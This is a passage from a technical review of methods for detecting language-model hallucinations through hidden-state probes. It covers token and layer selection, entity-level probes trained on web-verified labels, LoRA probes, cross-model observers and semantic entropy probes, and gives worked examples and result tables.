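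The probes recognised scattered errors well and repeated errors poorly. This fits the earlier point that a model which has learned a wrong birthplace stores nothing that conflicts with it. When the answers scatter, the model has probably learned no strong answer, and its hidden states seem to reflect that.

The probe had to separate repeated errors from other errors as well as from correct answers. It could detect that an answer was wrong but fail to predict whether the model would repeat it, so the low AUC for repeated errors does not directly measure how many of them a detector would miss.

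Repeated errors were easier to identify on other tasks, with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.91 on arithmetic and 0.79 to 0.90 on Winobias, one of the pronoun tests. Each Winobias question has only two possible answers, so there are no scattered errors, and identifying repeated errors is almost the same task as identifying errors of any kind.

### Choosing among 30 answers

Orgad and colleagues also used their probe to choose between answers. The probe scored all 30 sampled answers to a question at the exact answer token, and they kept the one it rated most likely to be correct. They compared this with taking the most probable token at each step, picking a sample at random, and taking the most common answer. The probe's choices improved accuracy on trivia, Winobias and arithmetic. The gain was minimal on trivia questions that the model mostly got right, but reached 30 to 40 points in some of the groups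 where the model mostly gave a wrong answer, alternated between two answers or gave many different ones.

Comparing methods on these groups exaggerates the probe's advantage. If the same wrong answer makes up more than half of the samples, the most common answer is wrong by definition, so any method that sometimes picks another answer will do better. The improvement over all questions is a fairer measure of how useful the probe is.

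Orgad and colleagues conclude from these results that a model can encode the right answer and still consistently generate a wrong one. The experiment shows that the hidden states often differ between right and wrong answers to the same question, even when the model writes the wrong one more often. It doesn't show that the model could have produced the right answer reliably, because the probe could choose the right answer only if it appeared among the samples, and recognising an answer is often easier than recalling it. The probe also adds information it learned from thousands of graded answers. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to reduce errors.

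*Inside-Out* (2025) tests for hidden knowledge more directly. It trains a probe to separate several answers to one question, then compares the probe's scores with scores computed from the model's output probabilities. If the probe ranks the answers better, the hidden states contain information that those probabilities don't reveal.

Orgad and colleagues' probes could choose among competing answers, while those of Servedio and colleagues did little better than guessing on questions that the model got right about half the time. Servedio and colleagues' probes had a harder task because they had to classify each answer separately, with one threshold for all questions. A probe that chooses among samples only has to rank answers to the same question, so it can still choose correctly if all its scores are too high on one question and too low on another. Orgad and colleagues also used newer models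 and read the exact answer token.

### Reading several tokens or layers at once

The best token and layer to read vary by model. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, fitted separate linear probes at every layer and at the first and last three tokens of each answer. On questions about film roles, the best layers were around the middle of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B but near the end of Qwen2.5-7B. The best tokens were near the start of the answer for Mistral and at the end for the other two. On either of those two models, probing at Mistral's best position gave an AUC about 7 points lower than probing at the model's own best position.

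Mrykhin and Malykh found the best layer between the middle and the end of their Qwen3 models. Its distance from the last layer varied less than its relative depth. For probes that read after the answer, the median best layer was 9 layers from the end in a 28-layer model, 11 in a 36-layer model and 7 in a 64-layer model. Anyone building a probe therefore has to search for the best layer again in each new model. Several designs avoid some of this search by having the detector learn where to read.

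**Adaptive token selection.** Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, feed the detector the hidden states of all answer tokens at one layer. They train a small two-layer network that gives every token an error score between 0 and 1. The score S for the whole answer is the average of its k highest token scores, where k is one more than a tenth of the number of tokens, rounded down. Training minimises

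L = 1 − S(wrong answer) + S(right answer)

plus a penalty for large jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. A 10-token answer has k = 2. If the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.7 in a wrong answer and 0.3 and 0.1 in a right one, then S is 0.8 and 0.2, and L is 0.4 before the penalty. The labels apply to whole answers, so nobody has to mark which tokens are wrong. This works because a right answer should contain no suspicious tokens, while a wrong one needs only a few.

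**Cross-layer attention (CLAP).** In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues read only the last token, but at every layer. They compress each layer's hidden state to 128 numbers and feed these to a small transformer as a sequence, with one position per layer. The transformer has one or two layers of its own and learns which of the language model's layers to attend to. A linear classifier then turns its output into a probability. They train the compression, the small transformer and the classifier, and leave the language model unchanged.

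**Whole activation tensors (ACT-ViT).** Bar-Shalom and colleagues use the hidden states of every answer token at every layer. They treat these states like an image, with layers and tokens as height and width and the entries of each hidden state as colour channels. The image can be large, at about 0.2 gigabytes for a model with 50 layers, 4,096 numbers per hidden state and a 512-token answer. ACT-ViT first shrinks it to 8 layers by 100 tokens by keeping the largest value in each region. A linear adapter for each language model then converts the hidden states to a common format, and an image-recognition network shared by all the models produces the score. Training the adapters and shared network on combined data from three language models and five datasets takes under three hours on one GPU.

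**Learned prompt embeddings (PEP).** Mrykhin and Malykh keep the linear probe but insert a few extra vectors among the token vectors at the language model's input, most often at the beginning, and train them together with the probe's weights. The vectors act like an instruction that makes errors easier to detect in later hidden states. With five vectors and hidden states of 3,584 numbers, training adjusts 21,505 parameters. Because the vectors alter the hidden states of the tokens after them, the detector has to process the text again instead of reusing the hidden states from when the model wrote its answer.

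The next table shows how much each design gained over a simpler probe. For adaptive token selection, this was SAPLMA, the non-linear network from the previous section, because Niu and colleagues did not use a linear probe.

| Design | Compared with | Tests | Change in AUC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive token selection | SAPLMA at the last token | 3 models × 4 datasets | +0.002 to +0.093 | +0.023 |
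| CLAP | Linear probe at the last token, last layer | 5 models, averaged over 3 datasets | +0.001 to +0.025 | +0.013 |
| ACT-ViT | Best linear probe at a fixed token and layer | 3 models × 5 datasets | −0.006 to +0.071 | +0.028 |
| PEP | Linear probe at the second-last token, best layer | 3 models × 3 datasets | +0.005 to +0.113 | +0.064 |

The designs can't be ranked by their averages because the baselines differ in strength. CLAP's baseline reads only the last layer, which is often not the best one, so some of CLAP's small gain may come from access to the middle layers. Niu and colleagues tested on about 400 questions per dataset, too few for a difference of one or two points to be reliable. The figures in the table are for the basic version of their method. A fuller version reached 0.90 instead of 0.85 on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, but it also uses semantic entropy, which requires several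 sampled answers per question.

PEP has the largest gains, but the linear probe used as its baseline oddly did no better on larger models. The probe's AUC on the maths problems fell from 0.82 on the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.70 on the largest, and on trivia it did not improve with size. One possible cause is overfitting, since larger models have longer hidden states and Mrykhin and Malykh used the same penalty on large weights throughout. Rathmayr and colleagues gained nine points just by compressing the hidden state before fitting a linear probe, so a better-tuned baseline might close part of the gap. In eight of nine tests, PEP predicted errors from the question alone better than the linear probe did with the answer included. Training PEP on the 8-billion-parameter model took about 85 minutes of GPU time for trivia, and the slowest run, on the largest model, took about 27 hours.

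ACT-ViT also helps show whether a detector needs to locate the exact answer. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested it on the two instruct models and five of the datasets that Orgad and colleagues had used. In eight of the ten combinations, its AUC was no more than two points below what Orgad and colleagues had reported at the exact answer token. On TriviaQA it scored 0.84 on Mistral and 0.86 on Llama, compared with their 0.85 and 0.83. On HotpotQA questions with supporting documents, it was four to five points lower on both models. The training runs were separate, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a detector can get most of the benefit of reading the exact answer token without a second model to find the answer. Reading more hidden states is not enough on its own, since a plain neural network that Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained on the same shrunken block often did worse than a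 linear probe on one hidden state.

The choice of training answers can matter more than the detector's design. Suresh and colleagues trained each detector twice, once on only the model's most probable answers and once with randomly sampled answers added. On sampled test answers from the original Llama 7B, adding the sampled answers raised the linear probe's AUC from 0.76 to 0.89, and replacing that probe with CLAP then raised it by about another 0.01. On the other four models, adding the sampled answers raised the linear probe's AUC by between 0.01 and 0.08.

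## Probes that flag invented names, dates and citations in long text

The probes in the previous section gave each reply a single score, which is enough when the reply contains a single answer. A long reply, such as a biography or the history of a court case, can contain dozens of facts, most of them correct, and a single score cannot show which of them to check. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained probes that score every token as the model writes it, so that a system can mark an invented date in an otherwise accurate paragraph.

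*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) describes earlier probes that also scored each token. They detected contextual hallucinations in tasks such as summarisation, where the supplied document is enough to judge whether the output is correct. A long answer written from memory has no such document, so labels are much harder to get.

### Entities instead of claims

Fact-checking systems for long text usually split a reply into atomic claims, short sentences that each state one fact, and search for evidence on every claim. One sentence can yield tens of claims, and each may take several searches. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) replaces the searches with a probe. GPT-4o mini splits a finished reply into claims such as "George Washington was the first president of the United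 States". Each claim is then run through a language model separately, and a probe reads the hidden state at the claim's last token.

This works only after the model has finished at least a sentence. The claims are also rewritten versions of the text, so a false claim doesn't show which of the original tokens are wrong. Obeso and colleagues instead labelled entities (people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations). An entity occupies a definite run of tokens, called its entity span. Every token in the span can take the entity's label, and the probe can flag the entity as soon as the model has written it.

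They took the idea from *HalluEntity*, a dataset that marks false entities in 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5. That is enough to compare detectors, but Obeso and colleagues trained on far more, roughly 25,000 labelled replies.

### The prompts

The starting point was LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts that ask for factual information. These prompts often produced vague, general replies, so a set ten times larger, LongFact++, was written to get more specific ones. A language model proposed 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and wrote 20 questions on each. The set also includes 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 requests for text with references, and 500 questions about American court cases. The court cases are landmark ones because models often refused to discuss lesser-known cases, which left nothing to label.

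Each question ended with a request for as many specific details as possible, including names, numbers and dates. The replies therefore contain many entities and probably many errors, which is useful for training. But errors may also be more frequent in this data than in ordinary use, and if so, a probe's precision would be lower in ordinary use.

### Labelling with web search

Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each reply, searched the web for each one and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity had to be both real and correct in context, so a real scientist named as the author of someone else's paper counted as an error. Claude sometimes hallucinated text that was not in the reply, so Obeso and colleagues discarded any span that did not match the reply word for word.

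They counted both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" as hallucinations. They instructed Claude to use the second label for obscure details it could not confirm, so some correct but obscure facts must have been counted as hallucinations. A probe trained on these labels may partly learn to detect whether a detail is obscure.

Labelling one reply cost about $0.70 and took about 45 seconds. At that price, labelling the training set of about 22,000 long replies from five models would cost roughly $15,000. Obeso and colleagues released the labels so that others would not have to pay to reproduce them.

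The 84% agreement in the human check described earlier comes from only 50 entities, which a person looked up without seeing Claude's verdicts. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The check also does not cover errors that Claude never picked out.

Obeso and colleagues planted errors in text to measure how many Claude would miss. They had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages as conversation and then insert subtle mistakes, such as changed dates and misattributed quotes. Over 100 passages, Claude found 729 of the 904 planted errors, or 80.6%. It correctly labelled every planted error that it selected for checking, so all 175 misses were errors it had not selected.

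Claude also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Suppose 20 of the 100 entities in a reply are wrong. At these rates, Claude would flag about 16 of them and about 13 of the 80 correct ones, so more than 40% of the flagged entities would be correct. The test labels come from the same process, so a probe scores higher when it repeats Claude's mistakes, such as flagging obscure but correct facts, than when it classifies those entities correctly. Obeso and colleagues note that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than the errors models make on their own, so the labels on real replies may be worse.

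The choice of labelling model made little difference. When Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, relabelled 224 test replies, the probes' AUC rose by about 0.01. But the two labellers come from the same company and may make similar mistakes.

Other researchers have also found that locating an error is harder than noticing one. *Enoki* (2026) introduces a dataset of multi-paragraph answers from seven models. Its human annotators agreed on about 80% of the characters they marked, but much of that agreement would arise by chance because most text is correct. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58. The automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.87 for whole sentences and 0.57 for exact spans.

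### Training on "born in 2002"

The linear probe uses the same formula as before but gives every token i its own score pᵢ. It reads the token's hidden state at a layer 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. An entity's score is the highest token score in its span.

The labels apply to whole spans, but an error may be in just one token. Obeso and colleagues give the example of "born in 2002", where only the final token, "02", may be wrong. If the person was born in 2004, the tokens "born", "in" and "20" are correct. The hidden state at "born" can't reflect the mistake, because the model has not yet written the year. Copying the label onto all four tokens would train the probe to flag correct tokens.

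Their loss therefore has two parts:

L = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ wᵢ · CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ CE(yₛ, maxᵢ pᵢ)

CE is the cross-entropy penalty from the first section, and y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The first sum runs over all tokens. Its weight wᵢ (unrelated to the probe's weights w) is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for all others, because most tokens in a reply are outside entities and would otherwise dominate training. The second sum runs over entity spans and uses only the highest-scoring token in each.

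ω sets the balance between the two parts and rises from 0 to 1 during training. The table shows the penalties for made-up example probe scores on "born in 2002".

| Token | born | in | 20 | 02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's score | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Penalty if the span is labelled wrong | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| Penalty if the span is labelled right | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 2.30 |

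If the year is wrong, the four token penalties add up to 5.9, or 59 after multiplying by 10. At the start of training, when ω is 0, the span contributes 59 to the loss, almost all of it from the three harmless tokens. Halfway through, when ω is 0.5, it contributes about 30. At the end, when ω is 1, only the penalty for the highest score, 0.11, remains. Because the probe has already flagged "02", the loss no longer penalizes it for leaving "born" unflagged.

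If the year is right, the final penalty is 2.30 because "02" still has a score of 0.90. The penalty falls only when the highest score falls, so every token in a correct span has to score low.

Training includes the first part from the start because the second part adjusts the probe using only the highest-scoring token in each span, and an untrained probe gives its highest score to a more or less arbitrary token. The first part uses every token, so the probe learns to recognize errors roughly before it has to find the token that matters most.

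The weighting also limits the damage from errors Claude overlooked. Their tokens are labelled as correct, but they usually lie outside any labelled span, so they have a weight of 1 instead of 10. By the end of training, they no longer affect the loss.

### LoRA probes

A linear probe can use only what a weighted sum of the hidden state reveals. A LoRA probe also changes the hidden states so that they reveal more. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, a cheap way of adjusting a large model. Suppose a layer multiplies hidden states by a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a product of two thin matrices:

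W′ = W + BA

If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. Obeso and colleagues inserted such adapters in all layers before the probe and trained them together with the probe's weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, training took less than two hours on one data-centre GPU.

The adapters also change what the model writes, since the same hidden states go on to determine the next token. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues added a penalty:

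total loss = (1 − λ) · probe loss + λ · penalty

They tried two penalties. One is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, meant to keep the model good at writing text. The other is the KL divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and is zero if they have not changed. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and all other tokens together 0.2, and the adapted model gives 0.7 and 0.3. Treating the other tokens as one, the divergence is 0.7 · log(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.03.

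The next table shows how the adapters affected Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's reply to the original's, so 50% means no change in quality. MMLU is a set of exam questions in many subjects.

| Probe | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
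| LoRA, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Without a penalty, the adapters made the model's replies clearly worse. A strong KL penalty removed almost all of this damage and lowered AUC by only 0.004. Obeso and colleagues recommend it for practical use. The win rate of 52.8% is not evidence of an improvement, because win rates seem to vary by a few points without any real change in quality. With a KL penalty so strong that the adapters could hardly change the output, the win rate was 46.3%.

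The main results below come from LoRA probes trained with the weak next-token penalty, which lowered the 8B model's win rate to 34%. Detection scores would likely be slightly lower with a setting that preserves the original text quality. The table covers only the smaller Llama model, so the effect of a strong KL penalty on the 70B model is unknown. A developer could also generate text with the original model and use the adapted copy only to check it for hallucinations, but this requires a second pass through a model of the same size.

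One welcome change was that the adapted models sometimes became more cautious when Obeso and colleagues attached the probe at the last layer and used little regularisation. The adapted 8B model cited a 2019 study on collagen and arthritis, then wrote in its reference list that it couldn't find the study. The original model listed several studies in full detail and expressed no doubt. These are hand-picked examples, and the effect did not appear when the probe was at an earlier layer.

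### Results on long text, trivia and maths

Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with three measures of the model's uncertainty. Token entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens, and perplexity is high when the token it chose had a low probability. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The table gives the AUC of each method.

| Test set | Model | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
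|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long-form) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long-form, medical) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short-form) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
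| MATH (maths problems) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On long text, both probes did much better than semantic entropy. For the 70B model on LongFact, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.87 and the LoRA probe 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The probes did equally well on HealthBench, although they weren't trained on any of its medical questions. Probes for three other models, each trained on only 2,000 labelled replies, had AUCs on LongFact of 0.82 to 0.85 without LoRA adapters and 0.87 to 0.89 with them. Accuracy was similar across different kinds of entity, such as dates, people and organisations.

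Uncertainty is a weaker sign of error in long text than in short answers, partly because a sentence can continue in many correct ways. To compute semantic entropy for an entity, Obeso and colleagues cut the reply just before it, had the model write ten continuations and grouped them by meaning. After "She later worked at", the continuations could name several real employers, which would count as different meanings even if every continuation were true. A trivia question has one right answer, so different answers are much better evidence of an error.

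A baseline beat the linear probe in two cases, both with the 8B model. On TriviaQA, token entropy had an AUC of 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. At a 10% false positive rate, token entropy caught 86% of the wrong answers and the probe 76%. On MATH, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.852 and the linear probe 0.845, a difference too small to matter on 500 problems. The LoRA probe had a higher AUC than every baseline on all four test sets.

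The TriviaQA scores come from an easy selection. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. Servedio and colleagues made the opposite selection, and probes barely beat guessing on it. An AUC of 0.98 therefore shows that a probe can separate questions a model can reliably answer from those it can't when uncertain cases are excluded.

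The MATH result is more surprising, because the probes had learned to detect false entities and maths solutions contain few entities. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest token score. Longer solutions have more chances of a high score, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so length may explain some of the result. It can't easily explain all of it, because perplexity and token entropy did worse under the same rule.

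The probes are not yet accurate enough for a reader to rely on their flags. At a 10% false positive rate on LongFact, the LoRA probe on the 70B model caught 72% of the hallucinated entities. In a reply with 50 entities, 10 of them wrong, it would flag about seven of the wrong ones and four of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for deployment. They also tried having the model abstain when the probe's score gets too high.

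These figures also exclude false alarms on words outside the entities, because in the long-form tests Obeso and colleagues scored only the spans that Claude had marked. A product that highlights every high-scoring token without such a list would show readers those false alarms too. *Features as Rewards* (2026) handles this by training one probe to find the entity and another to judge it.

A non-linear probe might capture some of the LoRA probe's advantage without changing the model. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network on the released labels, using hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B. They report an AUC of 0.95 on LongFact, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe. At a 10% false positive rate, however, recall rose only from 69% to 70%, and on HealthBench the linear probe had a slightly higher AUC. Their table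 also has signs of an error, so the neural network's advantage needs confirmation. The accuracy of every probe equals its AUC to four decimal places, and token entropy scores 0.31 on TriviaQA, far worse than guessing, although Obeso and colleagues measured 0.94 on that dataset with the same model family.

### Training on short answers, testing on long ones

Trivia answers are far cheaper to label than long replies because each question comes with a reference answer. If a probe trained on trivia also worked on long text, labeling its training data wouldn't require paid web searches. Obeso and colleagues tested whether linear probes trained on trivia work on long text, using Llama 3.1 8B. They varied the number of training examples and repeated each run three times.

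On long text, the probes trained on trivia had an AUC about 0.10 lower than those trained on long replies. Adding more trivia questions improved the trivia-trained probes, but the gap remained at every training set size. On trivia, the probes trained only on long replies came within 0.05 AUC of the trivia-trained ones.

Long replies contain many kinds of fact, and errors can occur at many positions. The trivia data has one labelled span per reply, always the answer to a direct question, so a probe can do well on it by using cues that are absent halfway through a biography. Obeso and colleagues did not test which of these differences mattered. They trained their main probes on a mixture of both kinds of text, which worked best overall.

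### Reading text written by another model

A probe could detect errors through something internal to the model writing the text, such as its uncertainty when it generated a name. It could also detect that the finished text conflicts with facts many models have learned, or that it contains details few of them have learned. An observer model helps separate these explanations because it receives only the text.

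Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models on that model's own replies, then had every probe score the replies of the other four. AUC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe scored its own model's text. They also trained a probe for Mistral Small 24B on text written by Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own text. Labeled replies from one model can therefore be used to train a probe for another. But as Rathmayr and colleagues point out, a probe fitted to one model's hidden states doesn't work on another's.

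Most of the signal remained in these tests, whereas a purely model-specific signal would have disappeared. Another model must therefore be able to recover from the text most of what the probes detect. Model-specific information could still account for the last few points. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models with different training text also pointed to a small model-specific part.

The transfer does not show that the probes measure truth. Models learn from much the same web pages, so they lack many of the same facts. If an observer has no stored information about an obscure chemist, the model that wrote the biography probably had little either. Claude also labelled the text of all five models, so every probe could have learned the same patterns in its labels, including a tendency to treat obscure facts as false.

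Larger models made better detectors regardless of which model wrote the text, although their adapters also had more parameters. All the probes did better on text from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model writes correct facts that a small model reading the text has never learned and can't distinguish from invented ones.

Han and colleagues found similar transfer with claims. They trained probes on replies to LongFact prompts and tested them on biographies. When each model was probed on claims from its own text, the AUC rose from 0.73 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.76 for Llama 3.1 405B. On claims written by the 405B model, a probe on the 8B model reached 0.77, no worse than the 405B model's own probe. But each model processed the claims separately from the reply, even when it had written them. Its hidden states no longer contained any uncertainty from when it wrote the text,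 so probing the model that wrote a claim had little advantage over probing another model.

The same probes did worse on claims written by GPT-4o mini, a closed model, with AUCs from 0.62 for the smallest observer to 0.71 for the largest. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, found much less benefit from size. AUC varied by only 2.3 points across their seven observers, although the largest was eighteen times the size of the smallest. Their detectors combined several classifiers trained on 72,135 examples from five datasets, and this may have made up for weaker observers.

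Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, asked whether an observer could find the exact token at which a hallucination starts. They trained classifiers to label each token as the start of a hallucinated span, inside one, or outside one. Because few tokens start a span, they measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. A random detector's score on this measure equals the share of tokens that start a span, which was 0.005 in their test on text from Mistral 7B.

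The best classifier on Mistral's own hidden states scored 0.22, while SmolLM2, an observer with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.24 on the same text. The observer scored higher with three of the five classifier designs and lower with the other two. Gupta and Buscaldi ran the test once, and it contained only 57 starting tokens, all from contextual hallucinations. This is too little evidence to conclude that observers do better, but it gives no sign that Mistral's own hidden states held a large extra signal.

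The absolute scores are also low. On SmolLM2's own text, the most precise classifier was right 54% of the time when it marked a start, and it found 23% of the starts. Several of the classifiers also read later tokens before judging earlier ones, so they can't flag hallucinations while the model is writing. Gupta and Buscaldi chose the layers where correct and hallucinated text differed most, but this choice seems to have mattered little, since layers chosen at random did as well or better in a later check.

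### False relations between real entities

Entity labels work best when replacing one name or number would correct the sentence. If a reply gives the wrong birth year, the year is the entity to flag. Many errors can't be corrected this way. A reply might state that the US Senate never ratified a treaty because a certain senator opposed it. The treaty and the senator may both be real, and the treaty may have failed, but for a different reason. The error is then in the stated cause, so there is no false entity to flag.

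Obeso and colleagues found that Claude often marked a whole phrase or clause in such cases. Half of the spans it marked were at most five tokens long and 90% were at most 13, but many of the longest ones contained errors of relation. The probes can therefore learn something about these errors, as long as Claude marks them. An alarm on a longer span gives a reader less information about what is wrong, and it may come later, since a sentence can become false at its last word. Obeso and colleagues did not measure how many errors of relation their probes catch.

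*Halluverse-M^3* (2026), which tests language models asked to find hallucinations in several languages, suggests that the gap could be large. In every language, the models detected false entities most easily, then false relations, then sentences that were wrong as a whole. The models judged the text by reading it rather than using hidden states, so the result may not carry over to probes.

Each claim that Han and colleagues use is a full sentence, so it can express a relation. Their AUCs of 0.73 to 0.76 are lower than the 0.85 to 0.90 that Obeso and colleagues report for the two Llama models on LongFact. But Han and colleagues used far less training data and tested on a different kind of prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that entities are easier to judge. For a system that can wait until the reply is finished, claims cover more kinds of error than entities do. However, a second model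 has to write out the claims, and its mistakes affect every later step.

An entity probe has even less to flag when the error is in the reasoning. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains probes to judge each step of a model's written reasoning. On three models, its method of combining the hidden states within a step raised AUC by 2.9 to 5.8 points compared with averaging those states.

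In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) mark errors in maths solutions token by token, without dividing the text into steps or looking for entities. Four language models each mark passages as wrong, and a weighted average of their labels gives every token a score between 0 and 1. Min and colleagues then train a separate small model to predict these scores from the text. Unlike a probe on the model that wrote the solution, this small model needs its own full pass over the text.

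Their smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached an F1 score of 64% on incorrect solutions to a standard set of 500 maths problems, compared with 55% for QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model prompted to find errors. It also raised more false alarms, flagging about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 0.2% for QwQ-32B. In correct solutions to problems from a harder competition, it flagged about 11%. A detector with 8 billion parameters reduced these rates to about 1% and 4%, with an F1 score of 65% on the first set. GPT-5 and o3, two OpenAI models, provided the labels for these tests, so the scores measure agreement with those models.

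## Probes that estimate semantic entropy from one pass

Most of the probes described so far are trained on labels that mark text as right or wrong, which are expensive and often mistaken for long replies. A semantic entropy probe (SEP) instead predicts how much a model's repeated answers would vary in meaning, so its labels require no reference answers or web searches. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned but to give a new answer each time when it is guessing.

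### Measuring disagreement

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) set out how to measure this disagreement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*. The calculation has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. A second language model groups the answers that entail each other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together as answers to a question about the capital of France. If the question is where someone was born, "Paris" implies "France" but "France" doesn't imply "Paris", so those two answers go into separate groups.
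3. The semantic entropy H is the entropy of the groups, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Suppose a model gives the capital of Connecticut as Hartford six times, New Haven three times and Bridgeport once. The three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.90 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, if each had a different meaning.

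This version only counts answers, so it also works on models available only through an online interface. A fuller version that weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them performed about equally well.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, with one-sentence answers. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.79. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.69. They also showed each model its sampled answers and asked whether its own answer was correct. The probability it gave to "true", called p(True), reached 0.70. A linear probe trained on correctness reached 0.69, but it was a weak baseline because it had only 400 training questions per dataset and read the model's final hidden state, which is often not the best one.

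Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. They say the measure doesn't help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

The grouping can also be wrong. When a model answered a question about the launch of a television service, some answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The grouping step separated these compatible answers, so the entropy was high.

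For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy across those answers and the original claim. With this method, all the samples address the same fact. Obeso and colleagues sampled continuations of the text instead, so their low scores for semantic entropy on long text may understate how well the measure can perform.

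Sampling ten extra answers for every question takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy to reach the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average. Once trained, an SEP needs no extra samples.

### Training a probe on entropy

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. For each training question, they had the model write one answer using the most probable token at every step, and stored its hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers from the model to compute the entropy. They collected about 2,000 such examples for answers a few words long and 1,000 for answers one sentence long. Even the answers they call "long-form" are single sentences of about 100 characters, so all of their results concern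 replies that contain one answer.

They wanted a probe that sorts answers into two classes, so they labeled each entropy "high" or "low". To keep the values on each side of the threshold similar, they chose the threshold that minimizes the total squared distance of the values from the average of their side. For example, if four questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 2.3, a threshold between 0.3 and 1.6 gives the smallest total, 0.29. A threshold between 0 and 0.3 gives 2.06, and one between 1.6 and 2.3 gives 1.45. Putting half of the questions on each side worked almost as well.

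The probe is a logistic regression that outputs the probability that semantic entropy is high. Kossen and colleagues tried it at the last token of the answer and at the last token of the question. At the question's last token, a system could use the probe to decline to answer before generating any tokens.

Training these probes doesn't require anyone to grade answers. Kossen and colleagues took their questions from existing datasets with reference answers, but only to test the probes afterwards. A company could train probes on its customers' questions, which have no reference answers.

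### Does the probe really read entropy?

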